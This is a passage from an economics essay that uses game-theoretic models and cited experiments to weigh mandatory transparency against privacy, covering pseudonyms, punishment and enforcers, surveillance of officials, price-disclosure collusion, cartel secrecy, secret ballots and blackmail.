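A public record deters cheating only if cheaters can't escape it by taking a new identity. Bitcoin users trade under public keys, strings of characters that identify an account but not its owner, and anyone can create a new key at almost no cost. On many trading sites, a seller with bad reviews can close his account and open a new one.

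Wolitzky describes how Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed these "cheap pseudonyms" in 2001. No punishment can leave a cheat worse off than a newcomer, because he can always become one. So newcomers have to start at a disadvantage. If a cheat gains g today and returns tomorrow under a new name, being new must lower his payoff by at least g/δ to deter him, which is 1.11 when g is 1 and δ is 0.9. One way to do this is to require newcomers to cooperate with established traders who are allowed to defect on them. With ℓ = 0.5, one such deal gives a newcomer −0.5 instead of 1, a loss of 1.5, which is more than the 1.11 needed.

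These dues also fall on honest newcomers and on anyone who gets a bad entry by accident and finds it easier to start again than to live with it. Friedman and Resnick proved that if mistakes sometimes happen, names that are easy to replace limit what people can achieve in the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, however patient they are.

People suffer a similar loss when they can leave a partner and nobody has a record. Wolitzky shows that new partners then have to delay cooperation, because otherwise a cheat could move from one trusting partner to the next. With g = 1 and a 90% chance of surviving each round, they must first defect on each other for two rounds, which lowers a person's average lifetime payoff from 1 to 0.81. Costly gifts can replace the delay, and Wolitzky mentions wedding rings as an example.

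Fixed identities would remove the need for dues, but a voluntary system can't easily provide them, because the people who most want a second name are those with something to hide. This is one of the better arguments for compulsion, but it supports only a rule limiting each person to one record in a given market. A registrar could enforce that rule by checking identities privately and issuing each trader a single permanent pseudonym. Customers would see everything the trader had done under that name without learning who he was, what he earned or what he did elsewhere. A refundable deposit of at least 1.11, forfeited for cheating, would also deter a cheat who planned to come back, though it would shut out honest people who couldn't raise the money.

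## Who punishes and who is watched

A register with permanent names can let everyone see who cheated, but people still have to punish the cheat. When they can't do that by taking their business elsewhere, as with a polluter or a tax evader, somebody has to confront, sue or fine him, and punishment becomes a public goods game too.

Suppose a player pays 0.1 units to punish a free rider, who then contributes one unit he would otherwise have kept. With a multiplier of 2, the punisher's share of that unit is 0.5 in a group of four, 0.1 in a group of 20 and 0.002 in a group of a thousand, so she loses by punishing him in any group larger than 20. If the punishment reforms him for ten rounds, she loses only in groups larger than about 200. Even in a small group, she would do better if somebody else punished him. In *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, Muthukrishna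 (2018) calls leaving punishment to others second-order free-riding. His example is a queue in which everyone grumbles when a person pushes in, but hopes someone else will tell him off.

### People who punish at a loss

In experiments, many people punish anyway. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 participants into groups of four. Everyone received 20 tokens each round, and each token put into a common pool paid 0.4 tokens to every member. On the scale used here, g is 1. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds, while others changed members every round. All participants played ten rounds in which they could punish each other and ten in which they couldn't.

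In the rounds with punishment, participants saw what each of the others had contributed and could then give each of them up to ten punishment points. Every point took away 10% of the target's income from that round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30.

Suppose three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. He earns 44 tokens and they earn 24 each. If he had contributed too, all four would have earned 32. If each of the others spends one token to assign him a point, he loses 13.2 tokens, more than the 12 he gained by free riding. But a selfish member wouldn't spend even one token in the last round, since she would get nothing back. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn, so selfish players would never punish or contribute.

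Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of participants contributed nothing in the final round. With punishment, average contributions remained between 50% and 95% of the endowment, and in the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of members contributed their whole endowment in the final round.

In two extra sessions, Fehr and Gächter showed participants every individual contribution but gave them no way to punish. Participants contributed the same amount as when they saw only the group's total. In a later experiment, published in 2002, the same researchers made sure that no two participants met more than once, and 84% still paid to punish someone at least once.

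These results support transparency only if we drop the premise that everyone is purely self-interested. A selfish participant did well to contribute because others were willing to punish him at their own expense. Fehr and Gächter attribute this willingness to anger and, like Robert Frank, think emotions can make a threat credible. So the society needs many people who aren't purely self-interested and who direct their anger at the right targets.

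Punishers don't always target free riders. In 2008 Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported on a similar game played in 16 cities. In some cities, participants punished high contributors about as much as low ones, and the option to punish did not raise cooperation. Punishment of high contributors was more common in countries with weak civic norms and a weak rule of law. A public list of contributions makes the most generous people as easy to find as the free riders, so it could help people punish either group.

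Errors in the record can also cancel the benefit of peer punishment. Ambrus and Greiner (2012) studied a 50-round game in which some groups saw accurate records, while in others each contribution had a 10% chance of appearing as a failure to contribute. With accurate records, harsher punishments raised average earnings, even after subtracting the cost of punishing. With errors, groups that could impose ordinary punishments earned less than groups that could not punish, and groups that could impose severe punishments earned about the same as groups that could not punish.

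### Giving an enforcer a reason to act

Large societies usually leave punishment to police, courts and inspectors paid from taxes. This deals with second-order free-riding among citizens, but an enforcer may also prefer to avoid the effort. He can choose whether to look for offences, as in the inspection game, and whether to act on the ones he finds.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat the enforcer as another self-interested player. In their basic model, producers do burdensome work that benefits everyone, including the enforcer. The enforcer then sees what each producer did and can put effort into hurting any of them. Everyone sees all of these actions, including the enforcer's.

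In a hypothetical group of ten producers and one enforcer, a producer who cooperates loses 1 per round and gives each of the other ten people 0.2. The enforcer therefore receives 2 per round when all the producers cooperate. He must impose a loss of at least 1 to deter a cheat, and we assume that doing so lowers his own payoff by 1.

Under grim trigger, all cooperation ends permanently after anyone cheats, whatever the enforcer does. Punishing the cheat would lower the enforcer's own payoff by 1 and gain him nothing, so he doesn't do it, and the group gets no benefit from his power. Wolitzky notes that in this model grim trigger always gives the most cooperation when there is no enforcer, and never does when there is one.

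In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's solution, future cooperation depends on whether the enforcer punishes a cheat. If he punishes the cheat once, everyone cooperates again in the next round, but if he fails to, cooperation ends forever. He loses 1 now by punishing but keeps an income of 2 in every later round, which is worth 2δ/(1−δ), so he punishes if δ is at least one third. If all eleven people were producers and relied on grim trigger, they would need a δ of at least one half.

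Having producers withdraw their work from a cheat, in addition to punishing him, weakens deterrence or leaves it unchanged if each unit the enforcer spends on punishment costs the cheat at least one unit. Each unit of benefit the producers withhold costs the cheat one unit directly. But it also reduces the enforcer's stake in the future by one unit, so he is willing to spend one unit less on punishment.

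When the enforcer is less effective, it works better to combine his punishment with a pause in the other producers' cooperation. Suppose each unit he spends reduces the cheat's payoff by only 0.1, and δ is 0.5. Renewed cooperation is worth 2 to the enforcer, so he will impose a loss of at most 0.2, far less than the cheat's gain of 1. Now suppose the cheat must also cooperate for one round while the other producers stop, which loses him 0.9 in present value. Renewed cooperation is then worth only 1.1 to the enforcer, so the most he will impose falls to 0.11. The cheat's two losses total 1.01, just enough to outweigh his gain.

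Relying on enforcers also makes accidents less dangerous. Under contagion, one person's mistake can start a collapse. With enforcers, a collapse requires two mistakes, one by a producer and another by the enforcer responding to it. If each happens independently 1% of the time, a given producer's action leads to a collapse once in 10,000 cases instead of once in 100.

In this model, citizens have a reason to watch the enforcer closely. They don't have to punish each other, but they must be able to tell whether he punished the people he should have. If he can hide a failure to punish, the threat that motivates him disappears.

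As with grim trigger, though, the producers would probably rather call off the threatened collapse than go through with it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss a hierarchy in which senior enforcers discipline junior ones, and only those at the top depend on the public's reaction. They also consider enforcers who punish each other. Either arrangement reduces how often the public would have to act, but the public would probably still prefer not to carry out its threat against enforcers at the top.

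The basic analysis also leaves out cases where several people cheat at once. Suppose there are 1,000 producers, the enforcer still receives 2 per round, and 1% of producers fail by accident. He would have to spend 10 per round on punishment, so he would be better off letting cooperation end. A large society needs enough enforcers to handle all the recorded offences, and must make the job worth doing.

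Some institutions can deter cheating without using force. Wolitzky describes a model by Hadfield and Weingast in which a seller deals with two buyers who can't talk to each other. Suppose the seller gains 1.5 by short-changing one of them, and each buyer's future business is worth 1 to him. If only the victim boycotts him, he loses 1 and still comes out ahead. If a court hears complaints and publishes a ruling, both buyers can boycott him, and he loses 2. This works only if the court's rulings are accurate enough and the buyers expect each other to follow them.

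### Elites who are partly above the law

So far the law has applied equally to everyone except the enforcer. In *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) ask what happens if a share α of the population is an elite that the state can't fully punish. An ordinary person who breaks the rules suffers a penalty P, while a member of the elite suffers only ρP. The elite is above the law at ρ = 0 and faces the same penalty as everyone else at ρ = 1.

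Let B be what each person receives per round from everybody's cooperation. A person who does less than society expects can lose this benefit and may also suffer the penalty. The most effort that each group will make is therefore:

- δB + P for an ordinary person;
- δB + ρP for a member of the elite.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky look for the equilibrium that the elite likes best. In it, ordinary people work up to their limit, while the elite works less. Both the law and social norms favour the elite, since people expect less of its members. Everyone in the model can see what everyone else does, so a privileged class can openly live by easier rules even under complete two-way transparency.

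The elite may still choose to give up its immunity. If its members work harder, cooperation becomes more valuable to everyone, so ordinary people have more to lose by cheating and will work harder too.

Suppose the elite is 30% of the population, δ is 0.6, and an extra unit of effort by everyone would produce 1.5 units of benefit for each person. If each elite member makes one more unit of effort, everybody gains 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. This raises the limit on ordinary people's effort by 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, and their extra effort adds another 0.28 to everyone's benefits. That raises the limit again, and so on. The gains add up to 1.22 per person, more than the 1 that each elite member gives up by making the extra effort.

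| Elite's share of population | Benefit per unit of effort | Elite member's gain from one more unit of work by the whole elite |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.79 |

In the top row, the elite would like all its members to work harder, but each would prefer to leave the work to the others, and the threat of lost cooperation may not be enough to stop them. They can solve this by accepting legal penalties for themselves. In the other two rows, the gains are below 1, and elite members keep their immunity.

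A harsher penalty for ordinary people makes the elite less willing to accept equality. If the state can already force ordinary people to work hard, the elite gains less from the extra work its own efforts could inspire. This matters for surveillance because Acemoglu and Wolitzky use P for the state's effective power to punish, including its ability to detect offenders. A government that monitored ordinary people first could therefore weaken the elite's reasons for ever accepting the same rules.

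Greater power to punish doesn't always benefit ordinary people either. If the elite is small and above the law, ordinary people's welfare rises with P up to a point and then falls. At first they gain from each other's greater effort. Beyond that point, the state makes them work harder than is worthwhile even for society as a whole. Measured cooperation would keep rising even as their welfare fell.

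Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate the theory with Athens in the sixth century BC and Britain in the nineteenth, where limits on coercion came before greater legal equality. They also discuss Japan's Meiji reforms, which elites facing little pressure from below introduced to strengthen the country. These cases show how the mechanism might have worked, but each has many other possible explanations.

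### When players can bribe the punisher

Enforcers can also take bribes instead of punishing. Muthukrishna describes an experiment he ran in Canada with Patrick Francois, Shayan Pourahmadi and Joseph Henrich. The 274 participants played in groups of four to seven. In each round, everyone received ten points to keep or put into a common pool, and a randomly chosen leader could use tax money to punish players. In the bribery version, players could also offer points to the leader. For each player, the leader could accept the offer, punish the player or do nothing.

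The researchers varied the pool's return and the leader's power. Each point in the pool gave every member either 0.3 or 0.6 points, and each tax point spent on punishment took either one or three points from the target. For a group of four, g was 3.5 with the low return and about 0.3 with the high one, so the temptation to free ride was much stronger with the low return.

Introducing bribery reduced contributions by 25%. Powerful leaders were about twice as likely as weak ones to accept bribes. Self-interest predicts this, since a leader got back only a fraction of each point in the pool but kept any bribe he accepted. Where the pool's return was low, stronger leaders raised contributions if they couldn't take bribes and lowered them if they could.

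The researchers then tried two kinds of transparency, according to Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* (2017). In the ordinary bribery game, players saw only their own payoff and how the leader had treated them. Under partial transparency, they also saw how much the leader had put into the pool. Under full transparency, they saw every contribution, every bribe and every decision the leader made, without names. The table shows the changes in contributions in standard deviations.

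| Return from pool and leader's power | Effect of allowing bribes | Then showing the leader's contribution | Or showing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low return, weak leader | −0.21 | −0.10 | About 0 |
| Low return, strong leader | −0.53 | About 0 | +0.47 |
| High return, weak leader | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| High return, strong leader | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Transparency lowered contributions in only one case, when the return was low, the leader was weak and players saw only the leader's contribution. Full transparency had no effect when the return was low and the leader was weak, and it raised contributions in all other conditions. With a low return and a strong leader, it almost undid the damage from bribery.

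Muthukrishna suggests that transparency shows people what others are doing. If most leaders contribute little, players learn that contributing is foolish, and they learn the price of a bribe rather than that they shouldn't pay one. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why partial transparency did worse than full transparency, as Nautilus also points out. The negative result is also fairly weak evidence. If transparency had no effect, eight independent comparisons would still produce at least one result significant at the 5% level about a third of the time.

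The experiment also left out much of what might make transparency work. Players couldn't punish or dismiss a corrupt leader, and the leader was drawn at random each round, so he had no reputation to protect. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, by contrast, an enforcer does his job because people who see him fail will stop cooperating. Since exposure had almost no consequences for the leader in the experiment, it is perhaps surprising that it helped as often as it did.

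### Watching the watchers

David Brin proposes to guard against corrupt enforcers by letting citizens watch them too. In *Privacy and Power* (2008), the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that this ignores the difference in power between citizens and enforcers. A police officer who learns your name can search databases, open a file on you or put you on a watch list, while you can't do anything comparable after seeing the officer's identification.

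Schneier's general claim is that information is worth more to people who already have more power. Suppose the leverage that people gain from information is proportional to their existing power, and that an official has ten times as much power as a citizen. The four possible arrangements then look like this:

| Who is visible | Official's leverage over citizen | Citizen's leverage over official | Official's advantage |
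|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Citizen only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Official only | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Mutual visibility increases the official's advantage by 9 compared with privacy for both, as Schneier fears, but reduces it by 1 compared with one-way surveillance. Much of the dispute is therefore about what would happen without a transparency rule. One reader who replied to Schneier took Brin to mean that those in authority will get the information one way or another, so the public should demand openness in return. *Panopticon Problems*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, takes a similar view. It argues that a society with little surveillance is unlikely to last, because cameras and tracking devices are cheap and useful for other purposes.

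Schneier prefers the arrangement in which only officials are watched. He supports cameras trained on police and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and he wants the police to record all interrogations. His main example is Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old arrested in New York in 2005 over a shooting, who secretly recorded his questioning on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that the questioning had taken place. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

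The story supports Brin on one point. A recording by the weaker party did restrain the stronger one, because a court was prepared to act on the evidence. Another of Schneier's readers argued that in a truly transparent society, citizens could also inspect the officer's own database searches for patterns of abuse and take them to his superiors or the press.

Whether this would restrain him depends on how likely he is to be punished. Suppose an officer gains 1 by misusing a file and loses 5 if he is dismissed. If citizens detect every misuse but only 10% of complaints lead to dismissal, his expected loss is 0.5, so he continues. At 25%, it is 1.25, so he stops. In the table above, the citizen acts alone, but an independent court or a free press can give her much more power over him. Without either, she may have no way to stop him even if she sees everything he does.

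### Who would exempt themselves

Many critics doubt that two-way transparency would ever happen. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Transparent Society* expected governments to carry out the plan "exactly halfway", making ordinary people's lives visible while those in power found reasons, such as national security, to keep their own privacy. Those in power would then use what they knew against anyone who tried to organise opposition. The commenter compared them to police officers whose body cameras stop working at the critical moment.

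The post's author replied that he wasn't proposing a half-finished version, and that if an attempt failed partway through, people should undo the whole thing. But the officials who would have to undo it benefit from keeping it. Like a threat to punish that nobody wants to carry out, the promise to undo it isn't credible unless there is some further reason to follow through. He also conceded that he might have to drop the idea entirely if a country turned out to need secret services.

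The order of the steps toward transparency therefore matters. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that nobody can install universal surveillance all at once, and each stage may shift power to one side even if the final result would be balanced. Another commenter on the LessWrong post thought advocates should focus on making the watchers visible, since surveillance of ordinary people is already far more common. If officials open their own records before they can inspect everyone else's, a reform that stops halfway leaves citizens with more power.

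### Privacy as a prisoner's dilemma

Philosophers have also used the prisoner's dilemma to analyse the wish to expose others while staying hidden oneself. Each of two people can either leave the other alone or expose them. Suppose each person values their own privacy at 2 and information about the other at 1.

| | Other person leaves her alone | Other person exposes her |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves the other alone** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
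| **Exposes the other** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each person gains 1 by exposing the other, whatever the other does. So both do it and end up with −1 each, when they could have had 0 if neither had exposed the other. On the scale used for other deals, g and ℓ are both 1. Two rational people therefore produce more transparency than either wants.

The argument depends on people valuing their privacy more than others value the information. If the reverse were true, both people would gain from mutual exposure and there would be no dilemma. The reverse may be true of a restaurant's hygiene record, but it seems much less likely for a customer's medical history.

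A universal mandate prevents anyone from enjoying privacy while exposing others, but it does so by forcing everybody into the bottom right corner of the table, which both players would like to avoid. To move them to the top left corner, a government would have to penalise people for exposing others. An expected fine above 1 for prying would make restraint the dominant choice, just as a large enough fine makes honesty dominant in trade.

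Defenders of the mandate can reply that the table leaves out its main purpose, which is to make people honest in their other dealings. If that honesty is worth an extra d to each person, the mandate gives everyone d − 1, which is better than mutual privacy if d is more than 1. However, d should include only the benefit that full visibility adds to less intrusive methods, such as random audits, binding judgments and lists of unpaid debts to victims. If those methods already prevent most cheating, little benefit remains to offset the loss of privacy.

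The dilemma also assumes that each person can expose the other. A government that can see its citizens without being seen is in the bottom left-hand corner and receives 1. Under a two-way mandate, its officials would lose their own privacy, worth 2. Self-interested officials would accept this only if their openness brought them more than 2 in extra cooperation from the public, or if somebody could force them. An elite gives up its legal immunity under nearly the same condition. We therefore can't assume that everyone would comply, because the people with the most reason to evade the mandate would also write its exemptions.

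## Collusion and coercion made easier by visibility

Two sellers who agree to keep prices high face the same problem as two strangers who agree on a trade. Each would gain by breaking the agreement, and no court will enforce it. If they can see each other's prices and expect to compete for years, they can keep the agreement for the same reasons honest traders can, and their customers pay more as a result.

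Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 2 per unit, and customers buy 10−p units in total at a price of p. If the firms compete, the price falls to 2 and neither makes a profit. If they agree on a price of 6, they sell four units and earn 8 each. Customers lose 24, because they pay 16 more for the units they still buy and miss out on purchases that would have benefited them by 8. The firms' cooperation therefore leaves society 8 worse off.

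### How quickly a discount comes to light

A firm that secretly charges slightly less than 6 takes the whole market and earns almost 16 instead of 8, so its temptation gain g is about 1. If the other firm finds out after T months and then competes for ever, the discounter earns double for T months and nothing afterwards. The agreement is an equilibrium if

δ^T ≥ g/(1+g),

which is the formula for contagion among strangers, except that T is now the time before a rival notices. With n equal sellers, a discounter gains the business of all the others, so g is n−1.

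| Months before the others notice | Minimum monthly δ, two sellers | Minimum monthly δ, five sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Faster detection makes collusion possible for less patient firms. But a firm that discounts the future by only 5% a year has a monthly δ of 0.996, which is high enough to sustain collusion in every row of the table. Customers are better protected if rivals never find out about price cuts, because then no δ below 1 is high enough. In 1964, the economist George Stigler made observation of rivals central to the theory of cartels. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) summarise this line of work by saying that colluding firms need to see the prices their rivals actually charge and spot changes quickly, or collusion tends to break down.

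### What happened when governments published prices

Danish competition law in the early 1990s aimed for "the largest possible transparency of competitive conditions". Ready-mixed concrete was one of the markets that worried the authorities. It normally has to be delivered within about two hours, so a builder can usually choose among fewer than five plants. Firms posted list prices but negotiated confidential discounts averaging at least a quarter of the list price. In October 1993 the Competition Council decided to collect invoices from 18 plants and publish what each one really charged, hoping builders would shop around.

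The first figures came out in April 1994. Between January and October of that year, the average price of the two grades of concrete covered rose by 19%, while consumer prices rose by about 2%. Prices at four plants around Aarhus rose by 20–25% between April and July. Early on, these plants' prices differed from their average by up to 30%. By late 1995 they differed by 2–4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

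Albaek and colleagues considered whether a building boom could explain the increase. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994, but it had been more than 50% higher in 1987, when plants were using only about 41% of their capacity. Wages hardly moved, and cement got cheaper. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the Council covered only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants had no close neighbours to coordinate with. This pattern fits collusion well, but the researchers had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the Council published nothing, so they couldn't rule out every other cause. The Council stopped publishing in 1996, after concluding that the gap between list prices and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen.

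Compulsion mattered because the concrete firms' trade association could not easily have provided the same service. A firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to lie about them, but none of the firms could falsify the Council's invoices. Records that sellers can't edit help buyers avoid cheats, but they also help a cartel check on its members.

Chile provides stronger evidence, because its government introduced price disclosure in stages. From March 2012, petrol stations had to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The capital region went first, and the rest of the country followed by July. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, compared stations in six cities before and after they joined. Disclosure raised margins (the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price plus tax) by about 9% on average,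 with similar increases for all four major brands. Luco roughly estimates that the increase was worth about $27,000 in 2013 to the average station.

The effect varied with income. Margins rose by around 12% in the poorest areas and fell by 4% in the richest. Luco attributes this to how often drivers looked up prices, which he measured with data from a smartphone app. Stations gained more from watching each other than drivers gained from comparing prices where few people searched, but a station could win a lot of customers by cutting its price where many did. This explanation is less certain than the average effect, because Luco can't tell drivers from station managers checking on rivals in the app data, and how much people search may depend on other factors connected with prices.

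Suppose we extend the two-firm model so that only a share φ of customers compare prices, and assume, as before, that a price war leaves no profit. A discounter wins only those customers from its rival, so g falls from 1 to φ. A price website shortens the time before the rival notices the discount, but it also raises φ and therefore g.

| | Months before the rival notices | Customers who compare prices | Minimum monthly δ |
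|---|---|---|---|
| Before the website | 6 | 20% | 0.74 |
| Mainly firms use it | 1 | 40% | 0.29 |
| Mainly customers use it | 3 | 100% | 0.79 |

Collusion becomes easier in the second row and harder in the third. Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Luco cites Rossi and Chintagunta's finding that signs on Italian motorways listing nearby stations' prices cut margins by 20%. Ater and Rigbi found that supermarket prices in Israel fell several months after disclosure began. In Perth, Australia, where petrol stations had to report the next day's prices to the authorities, Byrne and de Roos found that firms took twelve years to learn to coordinate through the system. A short trial of a transparency rule could therefore end before firms learn to coordinate.

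### Collusion in front of investors

If mandatory transparency covered conspirators' meetings as well as transactions, a cartel that depends on secret meetings would be much harder to run. But firms can also collude tacitly, by watching each other and responding, without making an agreement that a prosecutor could expose.

Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2019), in *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, looked for signs that firms turn to coordinating through public disclosure when secret agreements become riskier. They used the spread of foreign leniency laws, which offer amnesty to a cartel member who gives prosecutors crucial evidence. Each law raised the risk of secret collusion most for American industries that traded heavily with the country that passed it. Between 1994 and 2012, listed companies in the more exposed industries became less likely to black out details, such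 as prices, in the customer contracts they had to file publicly. After Canada adopted its leniency programme, for example, three American drug companies stopped redacting their sales contracts. Managers also said more about products and markets on conference calls with financial analysts.

After the laws passed, profitability fell slightly at companies that disclosed more and much further at those that didn't. This could be because public statements had partly replaced secret ones. But managers may also talk more freely about their products when business is going well, so the comparison of profits is weaker evidence than the change in disclosure. Bourveau and colleagues see a conflict between securities law, which requires firms to tell investors more, and competition law, which is meant to keep rivals from coordinating. A rule that opened all contracts to everyone would resolve this conflict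 entirely in favour of disclosure.

### Cartels that keep secrets from their own members

Some cartels have taken trouble to keep their members from seeing each other's data, which suggests that visibility does not always help collusion. Members of a graphite cartel passed around a calculator into which each firm secretly entered its own sales, so they all saw the total but not each other's figures. Cartels in plasterboard, copper tubes and plastics sent their data to an intermediary that returned only aggregates.

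In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) argue that information helps a cartel catch cheats and adjust its prices to market conditions, but also helps a potential cheat choose the most profitable way to cheat. This last effect outweighs the other two when each firm has a home market and promises to stay out of the others'. A firm will notice a rival selling in its home market without shared data, and it needs to know only its own market to set its price. Detailed figures on other firms' markets would mainly help a potential cheat decide which one to enter.

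In one of their examples, demand in each market is either high or low and usually stays that way. The home firm charges 2 when demand is high and 1.5 when it is low, and an invading firm has a unit cost of 1. If the invader doesn't know the state of demand, it can undercut the low price everywhere, or undercut the high price and win only the high-demand markets. Either way it gains an average of 1 per market. If it can see every firm's past prices and sales, it can undercut the price in each market and gain an average of 1.375, so the other firms need a stronger threat to keep it out.

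Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem assumes that firms always detect an invasion. When they may miss one, an intermediate amount of information can be best for the cartel. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the Danish case, where colluding firms had trouble detecting secret discounts. Publishing prices can help firms that share a market and harm those that have divided it up.

A group of builders in the Japanese town of Kumatori formed a cartel and took turns winning the town's construction contracts. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) uses court documents to show how the cartel handled large contracts, which members were most tempted to steal from the designated winner. The designated losers were told what to bid but not the winner's bid, which was sometimes much lower than theirs.

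For example, suppose a builder caught cheating loses future profits worth 10, and a contract could yield a profit of up to 18. If everyone knows the planned winning bid, it can't yield more than 10, or somebody will undercut it. Now suppose the designated winner secretly chooses a bid that yields 10 with probability 4/9 and one that yields 18 with probability 5/9. A rival who bids just under the higher bid wins only five times in nine, so he gains 10 on average, the same amount he loses by being caught. The cartel's average profit rises to 14.4. Kawai and colleagues calibrated a fuller model to the ring's actual bids and estimate that random bidding could raise profits by about 56%.

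The scheme works only because the town publishes every bid, which exposes a rival who undercuts the higher figure even if he fails to win. If the town published only the winning bid and the winner's name, the cartel would catch him only when he won. His expected gain would still be 10, but his expected loss would fall to 5/9 of 10, or 5.6, so he would cheat. Kawai and colleagues prove that under that rule, random bidding brings this kind of cartel no benefit. By publishing less, the town could get lower prices and still let residents see who won each contract and for how much.

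Other evidence suggests that visibility can break up cartels. In *Does reporting transparency affect industry coordination?*, Goncharov and Peter (2018) studied firms that the European Commission penalised for price-fixing between 1980 and 2010. Cartels lasted an average of 9.5 years among firms that followed international or American accounting standards, which usually required more detailed figures than national rules did, compared with 11.4 years among other firms. They think the more detailed accounts exposed cheating by cartel members sooner and so led to price wars. The difference was larger in cartels whose members had more opportunity or reason to cheat.

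In the basic theory, faster detection prevents cheating, so there are no price wars. The evidence fits this theory if some firms cheat anyway, perhaps because they are less patient than their partners. But the sample includes only cartels that the Commission caught, so it excludes any that good accounts helped to survive undetected. Goncharov and Peter tried to correct for this but still describe their results as suggestive.

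It also matters whether every firm has the same information. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, examined a petrol market in which competition weakened after an antitrust settlement cut off one firm's access to detailed data on its rivals' prices. Their explanation is that a firm that can't see its rivals' price changes can't respond to them, which can commit it to its own price. Taking information away from one firm is therefore no more certain to help customers than giving it to everybody.

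### Why ballots are secret

Vote buying is a trade that society wants to prevent. Suppose a candidate's agent values a vote at $30 and offers a voter $20 for it. She would need $8 to vote against her own preference. If both keep their word, he gains $10 and she gains $12. But if her ballot is secret, she can take the $20 and vote as she likes. He expects this and doesn't pay. The secret ballot leaves them in a one-off prisoner's dilemma with no record of cheating and no penalty for it, which is the situation mandatory transparency is meant to abolish.

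A voter may sell her vote for little because one vote rarely decides an election. In an evenly split electorate of a million, the chance that her vote decides the result is about 0.08%. Even if the result is worth $10,000 to her, her vote is worth only about $8. If a buyer could verify votes and bought enough of them to swing the election, everyone who shared her preference would lose $10,000, including those who had sold their votes for $20. Selling a vote is thus like withholding a contribution in a public goods game.

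Threats work in the same way. An employer who wants to dismiss workers for voting the wrong way has to know how they voted. He can learn little about any one person from the published total for a large district, but if a village of ten votes unanimously, he knows how all of them voted. Ballot secrecy therefore also depends on counting enough votes together.

The ballot protects voters only if they cannot prove how they voted, even when they want to. A right to keep their ballots private would not be enough, because if they could ask for a receipt, the agent would pay only those who brought one, and the employer could treat a worker without one as disobedient. This is the reverse of the argument about sellers, who shouldn't be able to delete bad reviews because that hides evidence of cheating from customers.

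Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has made a broader version of this point. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *The Transparent Society*, he argued in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that most incentive schemes rely on privacy. Once an act is on a permanent public record, outsiders can reward or punish it in ways the scheme's designer never planned for. Buterin published a further defence of privacy in April 2025.

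Suppose a scheme gives a person a payoff of u(a) for choosing action a, and an outsider wants to add a bribe or threat t(a). If he can't observe a, t must be the same whatever she does, so it doesn't affect her choice. If he can observe a, she maximises u(a) + t(a), and the scheme's designer no longer controls her incentives. The same problem can affect jurors, anonymous referees and employees who report misconduct.

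The commenter, who favours transparency, calls this a serious criticism but still sees "quite a lot of hope" of designing a robust society without privacy. One way might be to monitor bribes as well as votes. The agent and the voter gain $22 together from their trade, so an expected penalty of more than $22 would make it unprofitable. Cash payments would be easy to spot if all transactions were visible. But the agent could instead give the voter's brother a job or mend the road outside her house, and an employer's workers may know what he wants without being told. The officials who would have to prosecute might also owe their positions to bought votes. A secret ballot is much simpler, because nobody has to prove the purpose of every favour.

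### Blackmail and knowing how far to push

A blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret unless its owner pays. Some people defend blackmail as a kind of private law enforcement, because it rewards people for uncovering misconduct and because someone who expects to pay 50 for misconduct that gains him 40 has reason not to commit it.

Blackmail can let misconduct continue because the blackmailer sells silence. Suppose a seller gains 80 by cheating his customers, and a blackmailer who finds out charges him 50. The seller still makes 30, and the customers keep losing money without knowing why. The blackmailer would lose his income if the seller reformed. He also gains most from the secrets that would hurt their owners most, whether or not the public needs to know them, and he can profit by tempting people into misconduct or by revealing facts without their context. If the victim is an inspector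 or a judge, the blackmailer may demand a favourable decision instead of money.

Advocates of transparency have a strong reply, that nobody can sell silence about something everyone already knows, so full visibility would end this form of blackmail. But partial visibility could make it worse by letting more people discover secrets that most others still didn't know. Whether a mandate reduces blackmail depends on how far it goes and whether the authorities keep some of what they collect to themselves.

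Visibility can also make extortion more profitable, even when it reveals no secrets in the usual sense. Suppose a racketeer demands money from shopkeepers, each of whom will fight back if the demand exceeds a personal limit. The limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a fight costs the racketeer 20. If he doesn't know anyone's limit, his best plan is to demand 40 from everybody. Sixty per cent of them pay, so he collects an average of 24 per shopkeeper. If he knows every limit, he demands exactly that amount from each shopkeeper and collects 50 on average, without a fight. If a fight cost him 100, an uninformed racketeer would do best to demand nothing, but an informed one would still collect 50.

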